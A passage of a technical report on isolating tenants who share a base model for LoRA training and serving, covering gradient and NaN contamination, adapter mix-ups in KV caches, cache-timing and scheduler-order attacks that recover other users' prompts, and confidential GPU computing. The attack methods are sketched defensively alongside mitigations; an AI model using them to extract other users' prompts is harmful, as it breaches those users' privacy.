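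Loss scaling has a similar weakness. Programs that train in the 16-bit format fp16 multiply the loss by a large number so that small gradients don't round to zero. If any gradient overflows, the program usually skips that step and reduces the multiplier. With one multiplier for all tenants, a single unstable job can make the others skip steps too.

A gradient can also become NaN, the marker for an invalid number, for example because the learning rate is too high. Xue and colleagues claim that MuxTune's separate calculations keep such a failure from spreading. This is true of the batched multiplication, because each row of the result depends on only one row of input. But zero times NaN is still NaN, so a program that excludes other tenants' rows by multiplying them by zero doesn't exclude the invalid ones. With joint clipping, one NaN makes the combined norm invalid, and scaling the gradients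 by that norm ruins every adapter in a single step.

### What other platforms claim

Several other systems share a base model between training jobs. *Symbiosis* (Gupta, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) is a research design from IBM. Twinkle is an open-source training framework, and ModelScope promises users "Complete Isolation" in *Multi-Tenancy Training* (2026). TuFT is an open-source server that customers can use through Tinker's client library.

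| System | What each tenant has to itself | What tenants share | Support for the isolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symbiosis | A process with its adapter, attention layers and optimiser | A frozen base model in another process | A detailed design |
| Twinkle | Adapter weights, optimiser and loss function | The base model and a set of adapter slots | A short statement, without tests |
| TuFT | An adapter and its checkpoints | The server and the base model | A description of the interface, but not of how gradients or optimiser state stay separate |
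| Tinker | Its own LoRA model | A pool of machines that trains in lockstep | An account of scheduling, not of isolation |

Symbiosis has the structure that best isolates tenants. Each tenant's process sends its intermediate values to a shared process that holds the base model. The shared process combines rows from several tenants, multiplies them by the base weights and returns each tenant's results. Because a tenant's process never holds the base weights, a bug there can't easily overwrite them. Each tenant's process also computes its own attention and runs its own optimiser, so packing errors can't mix tenants' sequences in attention, and gradients aren't clipped jointly across tenants. The shared process could still send rows to the wrong tenant if it splits the results incorrectly.

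The extra communication takes time. For a single adapter on a model with 13 billion weights, Gupta and colleagues measured training steps 25% to 70% longer than usual, depending on the adapter. In return, an 80 GB GPU held five jobs instead of two.

Gupta and colleagues are mainly concerned, though, with a provider that tries to steal a customer's adapter. To prevent this, a customer can run its process on its own machines and add random noise to the values it sends. Because the base layers are linear, the customer can subtract the effect of the noise from the reply. The provider must see each noise value once to compute that effect, so the defense relies on the huge number of combinations across layers to stop the provider from guessing which value was used where. This protection may be weaker than that number suggests if the provider can test one layer at a time. For the security of the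 tenants' own processes, Gupta and colleagues refer readers to existing tools such as MIG.

Twinkle claims to keep tenants' optimisers and losses separate, which would prevent several of the errors above. But a buyer should also test how its *MultiLoraMegatronModel* reuses adapter slots. The program creates the slots in advance, five by default, each with room for rank 32, and a smaller adapter uses only part of a slot. Suppose the retailer trains at rank 32 and the insurer then gets the same slot at rank 8. Unless the program clears the slot, three quarters of it still holds the retailer's weights, and a faulty save could write them into the insurer's file. The default number format, bf16, rarely needs loss scaling, but Twinkle also accepts fp16, which usually does.

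TuFT has a setting for training the unembedding layer, which turns the model's final values into scores for each possible token. This is safe if each tenant gets a separate adapter for the layer, but training the shared layer itself would change it for every tenant. After each step, TuFT also returns figures such as the average gradient norm. A platform should compute these from the tenant's own rows, since a figure for the whole batch would reveal something about the other tenants in it.

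Tinker offers only LoRA, so it doesn't need to change the base model. In each cycle, the pool runs a forward and backward pass and an optimiser step, and both may involve several customers' models. Thinking Machines also says that gradients accumulate until the customer asks for an update, so the service has to keep those partial sums separate too. None of this suggests that Tinker mixes tenants up, but its public description of scheduling isn't evidence that it keeps them separate, so a customer with confidential data should ask for test results.

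*Loquetier* (2025) describes each adapter as having an "isolated container", but the term refers to an object inside the training software, not a container that limits access to the host.

Open-source systems at least let a buyer inspect the code. Moritz and Griggs (2025) released SkyRL tx, an experimental server for Tinker's interface. Its engine batches requests from different users, its worker holds the optimiser states, and its database tracks the models, checkpoints and requests. A reviewer would need to check all three, because an error in the database could send correct gradients to the wrong adapter.

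### Components trained on several tenants' data

Some designs share part of the adapter as well as the base model. Whether this counts as contamination depends on whose data influenced the shared part, when it can change, and what the tenants agreed to.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Pin Once, Swap Light*, propose a method called SALT that splits each tenant's update in two:

$$\Delta W_i = \bar{W} + \delta_i$$

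The provider trains and then freezes a shared adapter, $\bar{W}$, for a field such as mathematics or coding. Each tenant then trains only a private component, $\delta_i$, of rank 1 or 2. The serving engine keeps $\bar{W}$ in GPU memory and swaps the private components in and out, which cuts the memory per adapter by a factor of up to 16.

SALT trains $\bar{W}$ only on public data, so one tenant's data doesn't affect another's weights. A platform should treat this shared part as an extension of the base model. If the provider later retrains $\bar{W}$, the insurer's model changes even though its $\delta_i$ stays the same. The signed manifest for the insurer's adapter should therefore identify the exact version of $\bar{W}$ along with the base model.

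Li and colleagues contrast this with two earlier methods. Share updates a common set of directions for all adapters whenever a new user's data arrives, so each new user slightly changes existing users' models. Share is designed for continual learning, where one owner may control all the tasks and welcome the effect. Between competing companies, the same effect would be contamination unless they had all agreed to it, and it would give a malicious tenant a way to poison the others' models.

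Compress then Serve approximates all the finished adapters with one common basis. The insurer's served weights then depend on which other adapters are in the collection, and the provider has to recompute the basis when a tenant joins. The approximation can also reduce accuracy. In tests by Li and colleagues at rank 16, accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems fell from 53.9% with ordinary LoRA to 49.0% with the compressed version. They were comparing a rival method with their own, but some loss is normal when many adapters have to fit one basis.

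A serving engine can use a small draft model to guess the next few tokens and have the large model check them, which is faster than generating every token with the large model. Suppose a provider keeps training one draft model on all its tenants' live requests. If the engine accepts guesses that are merely close, one tenant's traffic can influence another's answers. If the check is exact, bad guesses slow the answers down but don't change their probabilities. Even then, answers would probably arrive faster for text that resembles earlier traffic, so a tenant could use response times to learn what other tenants have been sending.

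A tenant must agree before its data is used to train a shared component, and other tenants must agree before their models depend on that component. A general clause about "improving the service" is a poor basis for either agreement. The provider should name the component and the data used to train it, fix its version, and let tenants keep the old version or decline the component. Agreeing to share does not mean accepting poisoned data, so the provider still has to screen the training data.

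### Controls for a shared training program

Most of the necessary controls are cheap, because they restrict how the program handles small adapters and leave the large base model shared.

- Give each tenant its own optimiser, accumulated gradients, clipping and loss scaling. Adam stores the same two averages per weight either way, so this needs almost no extra memory, though many small operations may run more slowly than one large one.
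- Let the control plane assign a fixed identifier to each tenant, job and adapter, taken from the authenticated session and never from the tenant's request. The program should carry it with every row through both passes, and reject any message whose identifier doesn't match the slot's current owner. *MinT* (2026) describes a Tinker-compatible service that uses lasting operation identifiers and records, so that it still knows which adapter and checkpoint a request belongs to after a retry.
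- Write-protect the base, because freezing alone doesn't. Holding its weights in a separate process, as Symbiosis does, guards against bugs in the trainers. If everything runs in one process, the program should at least keep base weights out of every optimiser and compare checksums before and after each job.
- Pack only one tenant's sequences together, and apply any limit on tokens per expert to each tenant separately.
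- Select each tenant's rows by their index instead of multiplying the others by zero, and stop any job whose loss or gradients become invalid.
- Clear the whole slot between tenants, including unused ranks, optimiser state and accumulated gradients.
- Keep customers' code out of the shared program. If a customer wants its own loss function, its own machine can compute the loss and send back the resulting numbers.

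For ordinary jobs with these controls in place, mixing tenants in a batch is reasonable. For more sensitive data, it is better for tenants to take turns, so that no batch contains rows from two tenants. The MuxTune measurements suggest that this lowers throughput by roughly 6% to 36%. Tenants still need separate optimiser state, because it stays in memory between turns. Customers whose adapters would be very valuable to a competitor should have a separate training process and their own copy of the base model. The extra copy takes up GPU memory only while the job runs.

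## Keeping tenants apart while answering requests

Once the insurer's adapter is in GPU memory, the serving engine has to apply it only to the insurer's requests, while serving many other tenants in the same process. A mistake can change the weights a tenant gets, or change only the answers. Sharing an engine can also let one tenant find out what another has been asking.

### How one engine serves many adapters

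A language model handles a request in two stages. In the first, called prefill, it processes the whole prompt and stores each token's attention keys and values in the KV cache. In the second, it writes the answer one token at a time, and each request contributes a single row of numbers to each step. Fetching a large weight matrix from memory to multiply one row is wasteful, so the serving engine combines rows from many requests and fetches the matrix once for all of them.

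Adapters complicate batching because the rows need different extra matrices. Early systems ran a separate GPU operation for each request's adapter and lost much of the benefit of batching, according to *Serving Heterogeneous LoRA Adapters in Distributed LLM Inference Systems* (Jaiswal, Arun and colleagues, 2025). Punica, a research system, combined these into one operation. As in fused training, all the rows go through the base weights together, then each tenant's rows go through its own adapter. To match rows with adapters, the engine gives the GPU two short lists, one showing where each tenant's group of rows starts and the other showing where each adapter is in memory.

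S-LoRA, another research system, made room for more adapters by keeping most of them in the server's ordinary memory and copying those in use to the GPU. *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* (2026) describes how the adapters on the GPU share a pool of small memory pages with the KV cache. A page that held part of the insurer's adapter a minute ago may now hold keys computed from the retailer's text. vLLM and SGLang, two widely used open-source engines, also serve many adapters on one base model and can load new ones while running.

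Keeping the tenants apart therefore depends on a few tables inside one program. If the second list contains the retailer's address where the insurer's should be, the multiplication still succeeds, because the process is allowed to read both adapters. The GPU's page tables can't prevent this mistake because they separate processes, not tenants within a process.

These tables change constantly on a busy platform. Jaiswal and colleagues studied a week of traffic in October 2025 at a company with more than a thousand adapters in use. On one base model, five adapters received over 70% of the requests, and each of the others received well under 1%. Most adapters receive too few requests to justify their own server, so each server holds a changing subset of them. Their system, LoRAServe, copies missing adapters directly from the memory of other servers. Checking the stored file's digest would not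 verify these copies, so the receiving engine should hash the weights again when they arrive.

Batching also lets tenants slow each other down, because the GPU operations size their work to the highest adapter rank in the batch. When Jaiswal and colleagues served a rank-8 adapter alongside a rank-128 one, the slowest 5% of rank-8 requests waited at least 84% longer for their first token than on a server with only rank-8 requests. These delays don't affect the weights, but a tenant could use them to guess that a neighbour with a large adapter is active.

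### Loading and selecting adapters

If tenants can reach the interface an engine uses to load new adapters, one of them could load its own file under the name of the insurer's adapter. The insurer's next request would then run on the attacker's weights. A tenant could also load the insurer's private adapter under a new name and send it requests. That tenant could then use the insurer's model, and the model's answers might reveal some of the training data.

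Only the control plane should be able to load, replace or remove adapters. *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* argues that an adapter's owner should approve how it is loaded and scheduled, and that this approval should be tied to the exact weights and configuration the engine accepts. A platform that already signs its adapters can do this by having the engine check the signature and tenant before adding an entry to its tables.

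A request usually names the adapter to use. If the engine accepts any name, any customer can use any adapter, so the platform has to check the name against the list of adapters that the authenticated customer may use. Two customers may also give their adapters the same name, such as `support-v2`, so the platform should translate these names into internal identifiers that no two tenants share.

As in joint training, reused memory slots can cause mix-ups. The engine might give the insurer's slot to the retailer's adapter while one of the insurer's requests is still in the queue. It can prevent this by keeping an adapter in place while requests are waiting for it, or by checking the slot's current owner before running each request. These selection errors are inferences from how such engines work, not reported incidents.

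### How merging damages the shared base

If most requests in a batch use the same adapter, merging it into the base model is faster than computing its contribution separately. dLoRA, a research system, switches between the two methods as traffic changes. Earlier sections described what happens if the engine fails to subtract a merged adapter, but rounding can change the base model even when the engine subtracts it correctly.

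Many models store their weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps only eight significant binary digits. The gap between neighbouring values therefore grows with the size of the number. Near 0.01 the gap is about 0.00006, while between 0.5 and 1 it is about 0.0039. If a base weight is 0.01 and an adapter adds 0.5, merging and unmerging works as follows:

1. The format stores 0.01 as 0.01001, its nearest available value.
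2. Adding 0.5 gives 0.51001, which lies between the available values 0.5078 and 0.5117. The GPU rounds it to 0.5117.
3. Subtracting 0.5 leaves 0.0117.

The weight is now 17% too large for every tenant who uses this copy of the base. Merging the same adapter again doesn't increase the error, because 0.5117 is an exact value in this format. But merging and then removing an adapter that adds 0.49 would change 0.0117 to about 0.0098, so the weight can drift as the platform merges and removes different tenants' adapters. This counts as weight contamination, even though it can happen without an attacker or a bug in the usual sense.

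Fine-tuning normally produces updates far smaller than 0.5. If the adapter added 0.003 instead, the same weight would return exactly to its starting value. The damage is worst for weights that are much smaller than the update, and large models have many weights close to zero. A platform can avoid this by restoring the base from a clean copy after each merge instead of subtracting the update. The clean copy uses ordinary memory, 13.4 GB for the seven-billion-weight model measured earlier, and copying it back takes time.

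A simpler approach is never to merge adapters into a shared base. Jaiswal and colleagues suggest merging the few busiest adapters on dedicated servers. Nobody else uses those copies of the base, and the engine never has to unmerge the adapters, so rounding errors can't accumulate or reach another tenant.

### Why cached keys depend on the adapter

The KV cache saves work when several requests begin with the same text, such as a long set of instructions. The engine can reuse the stored keys and values for the shared beginning, or prefix, and compute only the rest. With an adapter, the key for an input $x$ is

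$$K = (W + BA)x$$

where $W$ is the base matrix that produces keys. For the same word, the insurer's key and the retailer's differ by the difference between their two $BAx$ terms. Values differ in the same way. Even an adapter that leaves the key and value matrices alone changes the $x$ that reaches later layers, so the later keys still differ. Cached keys are therefore valid only for the adapter that produced them.

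Engines usually find cached text by its hash. *Governing the KV Cache* (2026) gives the standard scheme, which divides the prompt into blocks of tokens and includes each block's hash in the next:

$$h_0 = H(\text{block}_0), \qquad h_j = H(h_{j-1}, \text{block}_j)$$

Two prompts have matching hashes up to the first block where they differ. The hashes don't include the tenant or the adapter. An engine can fix this by adding both to the first hash, since each later hash depends on the one before it.

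vLLM and SGLang generally keep adapters separate in their local caches. Large platforms, however, often add a second cache outside the engines so that one server can reuse another's work. Song, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Preserving Provenance in Shared KV Caches for LLM Serving*, examined three connectors that link vLLM to such a shared cache. All three built their keys from the tokens and some general facts about the model and left out the adapter. A server running the insurer's adapter could therefore load keys that another server had computed with the retailer's.

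To measure the effect, Song and colleagues trained two adapters to label reviews in opposite ways. One scored 94% on 100 short reviews when it computed its own keys, but 64% when it reused the other adapter's keys. In a separate test, replacing only the first quarter of the prompt's cached keys (33 tokens) cut accuracy from 92% to 76%, and replacing more lowered it little further.

Adapters with directly opposed purposes are close to a worst case. Song and colleagues found no significant loss on school mathematics problems when they mixed keys from two model versions, because the cached part was short and the model recomputed the text that determined the answer. Larger models also lost less in a related sentiment test. The loss was 14.3 percentage points at half a billion weights and 1.4 points, which was not statistically significant, at 32 billion. A platform still can't rely on losses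 being this small, because an insurer's adapter and a retailer's may well need to give different answers to the same opening instructions.

How often such mix-ups happen depends on how often servers use the shared cache. In tests with servers that ran the same model at different numerical precision, 1.5% of requests received incompatible keys when the servers' own caches were full of useful entries. The figure rose to 83.5% when servers running at the other precision had already stored every prefix in the shared cache. Newly started servers are especially exposed because they have nothing cached locally.

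SGLang 0.5.20 adds an identifier for each adapter to its shared keys, which kept the two opposed adapters apart. But it builds this identifier from the adapter's name and path, so when Song and colleagues replaced the weights without changing either, the engine reused all 5,376 tokens of keys computed with the old weights. An insurer that updated its adapter this way could get answers that partly depended on the old weights.

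In all these cases the adapter in GPU memory is correct, so hashing it would not detect the problem. The answers are wrong because the engine has combined one adapter's weights with another's intermediate results. The insurer would probably consider this as serious as weight contamination, but the platform needs different tests to find it and can repair it by clearing the cache.

### Collisions between different prompts

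The engine can also treat two different prompts as the same if their hashes match. NVD's *CVE-2025-25183 Detail* describes such a flaw in vLLM, which used Python's built-in hash function for cached prefixes. vLLM started each hash chain with the hash of Python's empty value, `None`. From Python 3.12, that hash was always the same, which made the whole chain predictable.

An attacker with an account who knew another customer's prompt could look for a different prompt with the same hash and send it first. The other customer's request would then reuse keys computed from the attacker's text, which could change the answer. OSV's *GHSA-rm76-4mrf-v9r8* (2025) rates the severity as low, at 2.6 out of 10.

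Version 0.7.2 fixed the flaw by choosing a new, unpredictable starting value each time vLLM launches. Collisions remain possible, but an attacker can no longer easily calculate them in advance. OSV's estimate is about one accidental collision per trillion requests, for a cache of 50,000 messages with an average length of 300. A cryptographic hash such as SHA-256 would be a stronger fix, but it would be slower and use more memory. It is still worth using on a platform whose tenants don't trust each other.

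### How a faster reply reveals another tenant's prompt

If the engine finds the start of a prompt in its cache, it can skip that part of prefill and return the first token sooner. A tenant can test a guess about someone else's prompt by sending the guess, asking for a single token and measuring the delay. An unusually quick reply suggests that someone recently sent text with the same beginning.

In *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (2025), Gu, Li and colleagues tested 17 commercial providers in September and October 2024. One account sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters, and a second account sent a prompt whose first 95% was identical. The researchers measured 250 response delays from such pairs and 250 from entirely new prompts, then tested whether the two sets came from the same distribution. Because the letters were random, an accidental match with a real customer's prompt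 was practically impossible.

Gu and colleagues detected caching at eight providers. Seven of these, including OpenAI with its text-embedding model, shared a cache among all customers on at least one model. For their chat models, OpenAI and Anthropic shared a cache only within a customer's organisation, as their documentation stated. After the researchers reported the results, at least five providers made changes, such as ending sharing between organisations or updating their documentation.

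The audit showed that an attacker could check for a known prompt, but Gu and colleagues could not reconstruct an unknown one. Reconstruction requires guessing the next token repeatedly, and they couldn't reliably detect a single extra cached token. Repeating a measurement doesn't help much, because the attacker's first attempt caches the guess. *The Early Bird Catches the Leak* (2024) had described attacks on system prompts and other users' prompts, but Gu and colleagues considered its reconstruction attack unlikely to work in practice. That attack ran without network delays and needed more than 200 measurements per token on average.

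*I Know What You Asked* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that avoids much of this noise by observing the order of replies instead of their speed. The attack targeted SGLang with a scheduler that gives priority to requests with the longest cached prefix. The attacker uses its own small model to generate likely next tokens and sends one request for each, surrounded by filler requests. The request with the correct token matches slightly more cached text, so the scheduler moves it forward and its reply arrives out of order. The attacker then keeps that token and starts on the next.

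The test server ran Llama2-13B on one A100 card. The attack recovered all or part of the prompt's private input in 99% of cases when the attacker knew the surrounding template. It recovered templates in 98% of cases when the attacker knew the input, and succeeded in 95% when the attacker had no prior knowledge. In one example, the attack used a total of 60 requests to discover a person's gender, age, weight and height.

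These results depend on a fairly quiet server. Wu and colleagues simulated users who each sent 40 requests every three hours. With more than 200 users, the attack recovered much shorter pieces of text because new requests pushed the target out of the cache. At that rate, 200 users together send less than one request a second, and commercial servers are usually busier. However, a platform with more room for cached text would keep each prompt available for longer.

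Heavy load also hides differences in speed. Pennas, Papaioannou and colleagues (2026), in *CacheSolidarity*, found that cached and uncached requests became nearly indistinguishable by timing at high request rates, when most of the delay came from waiting in the queue. The timing gap grew with the length of the shared text and the size of the model, and shrank on faster GPUs. Gu and colleagues saw no clear effect of model size on a commercial service, perhaps because the provider ran its larger models on more hardware. Load is unreliable protection, because an attacker can wait until traffic drops.

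### Services that report cached tokens

Many providers now charge less for cached tokens and state in each reply how many tokens were cached, so an attacker doesn't have to time responses to detect a cache hit. This matters if a platform forwards its customers' requests to another provider through one shared account, because the provider keeps its own customers apart but treats all of the platform's customers as one.

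Sun, Cai and colleagues (2026, *KeyPooling*) tested whether one account could read cache state created by another, using four requests from two accounts they controlled. The first account sends a long random prompt, the second sends the same prompt, the first repeats it, and the second sends an unrelated one. If only the second and third replies report cached tokens, the second account has read cache state that the first created.

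Sun and colleagues tested five open-source gateways, programs that forward requests from many customers to model providers. None of them gave each customer a separate provider credential by default. With a shared credential, all five allowed one customer to detect another's prompts at both OpenAI and Anthropic. On OpenRouter, a commercial relay, 12 of 28 tested model listings had the same problem. Those 12 carried about a third of the traffic the study considered. On one live route, the researchers also recovered eight consecutive pieces of a secret they had planted.

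Giving every customer a separate account with the provider is often impractical. According to Sun and colleagues, OpenAI separates caches by organisation and doesn't sell extra organisations through self-service. Anthropic separates them by workspace on its own API, with at most 100 workspaces per organisation. A larger platform therefore has to add a customer identifier that the provider includes when it stores and looks up cached text. The platform must derive this identifier from the customer's login so that an attacker can't copy someone else's.

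### How other requests in a batch change an answer

Even if the engine uses the right adapter and never reuses another tenant's cache, the insurer's answer can depend on what else is in the batch. One cause is rounding. As in fused training, the batch size can change the order in which numbers are added, which changes how the results round. In bfloat16, adding 1 to 256 gives 256, because 257 falls halfway between two available values and rounds down. Adding another 1 still gives 256, but adding the two ones together first gives 258.

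GPUs normally add in a more precise format and round at the end, so real differences are much smaller. They matter when two next tokens have almost equal scores. A change in the last digit can then lead to a different token, and the rest of the answer may change as a result. The insurer could send the same claim letter twice, with random sampling turned off, and get two different replies even though its adapter has no fault.

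Gu and colleagues found that when OpenAI's embedding model replied unusually quickly, the numbers it returned often differed from its normal ones by between 0.00001 and 0.0001. They suspected that the cache stored its entries at lower precision. Some slow replies differed too, possibly because they came from another type of GPU. These differences are too small to matter for most uses, but they could help an attacker recognise a cached prompt without timing the reply.

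Limits on how many tokens each expert can process, already a risk in joint training, can change answers more than rounding does. Suppose 64 tokens are each routed to one of eight experts, and each expert can process up to ten. If the retailer's repetitive text fills all ten places at one expert, an insurer's token routed there may have to skip that expert. The retailer could cause this deliberately by sending text it knows will overload a particular expert. An engine can prevent this by processing every token, however many are routed to the same expert, but uneven batches then take longer.

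None of these effects changes any weights, and each lasts only for the request it affects. But they make it harder to test for adapter mix-ups, because two answers to the same prompt may differ for harmless reasons.

### Controls and their costs

The most important controls for a shared engine add little overhead, because the engine only has to keep slightly more information about each request. Most of the overhead measurements below come from laboratory tests of real engines.

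| Control | What it prevents | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Only the control plane loads adapters, and the engine checks their contents | Unauthorised or replaced adapters | 1.06 seconds to fingerprint a 40 MB adapter from cold and 0.06 once warm, according to Song and colleagues |
| Every cache key includes the adapter's contents and the tenant | Reuse of another adapter's keys, and probing of other tenants' prompts | No measurable delay; more cache storage |
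| Tenants never reuse each other's cached text | Probing through response times or token counts | Up to 30% lower latency forgone, compared with the selective sharing that Pennas and colleagues propose |
| The engine adds numbers in a fixed order for every batch size | Changes in an answer due to rounding | Slower GPU operations, by an amount that depends on the model and hardware |
| A sensitive tenant has its own engine | Errors in tables shared with other tenants, and batch effects | Another copy of the base model in GPU memory |

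Song and colleagues tested more complete cache keys on both vLLM and SGLang. Computing the extra part of the key took 12.7 microseconds per request, and any change in response time was smaller than the normal variation between runs. But the cache has to store separate entries for adapters that had previously shared them by mistake. With four incompatible configurations, storage for the same prompts rose from 214 MB to 856 MB. When they kept the cache the same size and it overflowed, throughput fell from 42 to 15 requests a second. A platform should therefore enlarge its cache before it introduces the more complete keys.

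The team's vLLM version identifies adapters by name, while its SGLang version identifies them by a hash of their contents. A platform using names has to make them unique across tenants and change them whenever an adapter is updated. Including the hash in the adapter's internal name does both.

Adapter-specific keys also stop most probing between tenants who use private adapters. If only the insurer can use its adapter, no other tenant can match the insurer's cached text. This prevents no useful sharing, because cache entries computed with another adapter would be wrong anyway. Tenants who use the plain base model still need a tenant identifier in the key. vLLM supports one, called a salt, but it is off by default. None of the three connectors that Song and colleagues examined passed the salt to the shared cache. In their test, the victim used a salt, but an attacker on another server still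 picked out the victim's prompt from 100 candidates 93% of the time.

Estimates of the cost of separating tenants' caches vary because the cost depends heavily on what the tenants' prompts have in common. Pennas and colleagues let customers share cached text until the pattern of reuse looks suspicious, and report up to 70% more reuse than with full separation. Because their system reacts to reuse, it may still allow the first match, which could be enough to confirm a guess about a whole prompt. Sun and colleagues share only public text at the start of a prompt, such as the standard instructions of a coding tool, and separate everything after it. In a replay of 5,713 requests, this raised the estimated cost by only 1.7–2.5%. Sharing only public text is the better choice for a platform that knows which text is public, because a match on such text reveals very little.

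Gu and colleagues also mention delaying replies to cached requests so that they take as long as uncached ones. The provider would still save computation, but customers would lose the faster response. Delaying only the first token may not be enough, because an attacker can time the whole stream, as *Mirage* (2026) assumes. Separate caches are more reliable, but if they share one pool of memory, a tenant can still notice when its own entries disappear and infer that its neighbours are busy.

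Batch-invariant computation, which calculates in a fixed order, is worthwhile for customers who must be able to reproduce an answer exactly. An insurer might need this to explain why a model classified a claim as it did. Most other tenants would gain little, so the platform could offer it on a few servers rather than slow them all down. Batch-invariant computation doesn't remove the effect of expert limits, which need a separate fix.

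Jaiswal and colleagues estimate that a typical large base model takes about 200 GB of memory and an adapter takes 2 GB, so a tenant with its own engine needs roughly a hundred times as much memory as one that adds only an adapter to a shared engine. The busiest tenants may fill a dedicated server anyway. For a tenant that sends few requests but has very sensitive data, the platform could start an engine at agreed times and process the requests in bulk. It should also disconnect that engine from the shared cache, because the attack with 100 candidates worked between separate engines.

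## What encrypted memory and attestation add

A dedicated serving engine keeps other tenants out of the insurer's process, but the platform's administrators and any attacker who takes over the host can still read the insurer's adapter from the machine's memory. Confidential computing is a set of hardware features meant to stop both. The processor encrypts a virtual machine's memory. Before the tenant sends any secrets, the hardware gives it signed evidence of what software the virtual machine loaded.

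### How a confidential machine starts

Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) and AMD's SEV-SNP encrypt the memory of confidential virtual machines. The host's operating system and the hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines, never hold the key.

Since the weights end up on a GPU, the protection has to extend there too. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, describe the sequence for two generations of server GPU:

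1. The operator switches the GPU into confidential mode.
2. As the GPU boots, it checks that NVIDIA signed its firmware.
3. The driver inside the virtual machine and the GPU's firmware agree on a shared encryption key.
4. The virtual machine checks a signed report about the GPU and its firmware.
5. Only after that check succeeds can programs run on the GPU.
6. Before the virtual machine shuts down, the system clears the GPU's state.

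Data usually travels between the virtual machine and the GPU through a region of memory that the host can read. The sender encrypts each message and adds a tag that lets the receiver detect any change. Both ends also count messages, so the host can't replay an old one, and identical messages look different once encrypted.

Sources disagree about whether the GPU's own memory is encrypted. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) says that the H100's memory is unencrypted but that the newer Blackwell B100 adds encryption. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) also describes weights in Blackwell memory as encrypted. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) says that both generations restrict access to the memory but leave its contents unencrypted. NVIDIA's release notes (2025) mention encrypted video memory for one Blackwell card, the RTX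 PRO 6000, but not for the B200. A cautious buyer should assume that weights on an H100 or B200 are unencrypted until NVIDIA confirms otherwise. Encryption matters mainly when an attacker can probe the hardware, because access control is enough to stop other software.

### From measurement to key release

While a confidential machine boots, the hardware records digests, called measurements, of the software it loads. In attestation, the hardware signs the measurements and the tenant compares them with a list of approved values. If they match, the tenant releases the key that decrypts its adapter, which can stay encrypted in ordinary storage until then. A changed program produces different measurements, so it never receives the key.

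The tenant also has to know that the evidence is recent and comes from the machine at the other end of the connection. Otherwise, an attacker could forward a genuine report from an approved machine and collect the key on a different one. The tenant therefore sends a random challenge, and the hardware signs it together with the connection's public key.

Attestation identifies the software but doesn't show that it is safe. If the provider's approved image lets its engineers log in for maintenance, the attestation report will be valid and the engineers can still read the adapter. A tenant who wants protection from the provider needs an image that doesn't allow such access and that has been reviewed by someone the tenant trusts.

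### Confidential mode and shared GPUs

NVIDIA's confidential mode currently works with whole GPUs. Nertney and Mandakolathur describe only passthrough. According to NVIDIA's 2025 notes, one server can run several confidential virtual machines, each with one GPU, but MPS isn't supported. In NVIDIA's Kubernetes setup, however, Kata still requires all of a server's GPUs to go to one virtual machine, according to NVIDIA's *Supported Platforms*.

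Sources conflict on whether MIG partitions support confidential computing. NVIDIA's product page says that Hopper and Blackwell cards isolate each partition "with confidential computing". But in the forum thread *MIG + Confidential Computing*, a user who tried to combine the two got an error, and a reply says the combination "is not currently supported". Another thread, *Multi-Tenant Support in NVIDIA Confidential Computing (CC) on a Single GPU*, points out that NVIDIA's newer white paper no longer includes the case of several tenants on one GPU, and nobody there reports having made it work. Neither thread shows a date, so support may have changed, but a platform shouldn't rely on confidential partitions without a working demonstration on its own hardware.

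Blackwell makes it easier to give one tenant several GPUs because it encrypts the NVLink traffic between them, which Hopper's multi-GPU mode leaves unencrypted. Super Protocol (2026), a confidential-computing vendor, also lists a bare-metal mode for Grace Blackwell systems, in which the tenant has to build and harden the host operating system. That could suit a large customer renting an entire machine, but it would be a heavy burden for the insurer.

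### What it costs to run

Asad and Grunseid ran the same work with confidential mode on and off, on one server with eight B200 GPUs and Intel TDX.

| Work | Slowdown in confidential mode |
|---|---|
| Serving on one GPU, with a patched and well-configured engine | Under 1% |
| Serving on four GPUs | About 1.5% |
| Serving on eight GPUs | About 3% |
| Training on eight GPUs | 10–13% |
| Serving on one GPU, with SGLang as shipped and an unsuitable configuration | 35–39% |

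The large differences come from how often the processor has to send instructions to the GPU. Each submission took 3.45 microseconds outside confidential mode and 15.7 microseconds in it. In a test program that made about 181 submissions per token, generating each token took 2.4 times as long in confidential mode. When the program recorded all the submissions once and replayed them as a single CUDA graph, the slowdown fell to 4%. With several GPUs, encrypting the traffic between them adds overhead that this technique doesn't remove.

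Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which has an interest in reporting low overhead, though they also publish unfavorable results. None of the configurations they list served many adapters at once. Multi-adapter serving adds GPU operations to every step, so a platform should measure the overhead on its own engine before relying on the 1–3% figure. They also didn't measure attestation or the time to start a confidential machine.

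Copying adapters to the GPU should rarely be a problem. The encrypted path carried about 10 GB per second, so a 35 MB adapter would take about 3.5 milliseconds to copy and a 2 GB adapter about 200 milliseconds. Swapping whole models takes longer, and *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) cites an earlier study in which confidential GPUs swapped models more slowly than ordinary ones.

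Confidential mode requires a whole GPU, which will cost most tenants more than the slowdown does. A tenant that already has its own GPU for security reasons can add the mode fairly cheaply, but one that now shares an engine would lose the savings from sharing.

### Operators, neighbouring machines and tenants in the same engine

Whether confidential computing helps the insurer depends on where the attacker is.

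| Attacker | Without confidential computing | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Platform operator, or someone who controls the host | Can read and change the insurer's memory | Sees encrypted memory, but can still stop the machine |
| Another virtual machine | Can reach the insurer's memory by escaping to the host | Still finds encrypted memory after an escape |
| Another tenant in the same serving engine | Can exploit a flaw in the engine or its cache | Can exploit the same flaw |

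In the SAP attack, for example, administrator rights alone would not have exposed the adapters if the other customers' pods had been confidential machines, each customer had released its keys only after attestation, and the machines had blocked the cluster's own commands for opening a shell inside a pod.

A tenant in the same serving engine is already inside the protected area. The processor decrypts memory for any instruction the engine runs and cannot distinguish the insurer's adapter from the retailer's. If the engine sends the insurer's request through the retailer's adapter, the attestation report is the same. An attacker can also still probe the shared cache by timing responses, because this requires only ordinary requests.

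The platform could give each tenant its own confidential machine, so the other tenants would run in neighbouring machines. Without support for GPU partitions, each tenant would again need at least one whole GPU.

### A private adapter service on Intel TDX

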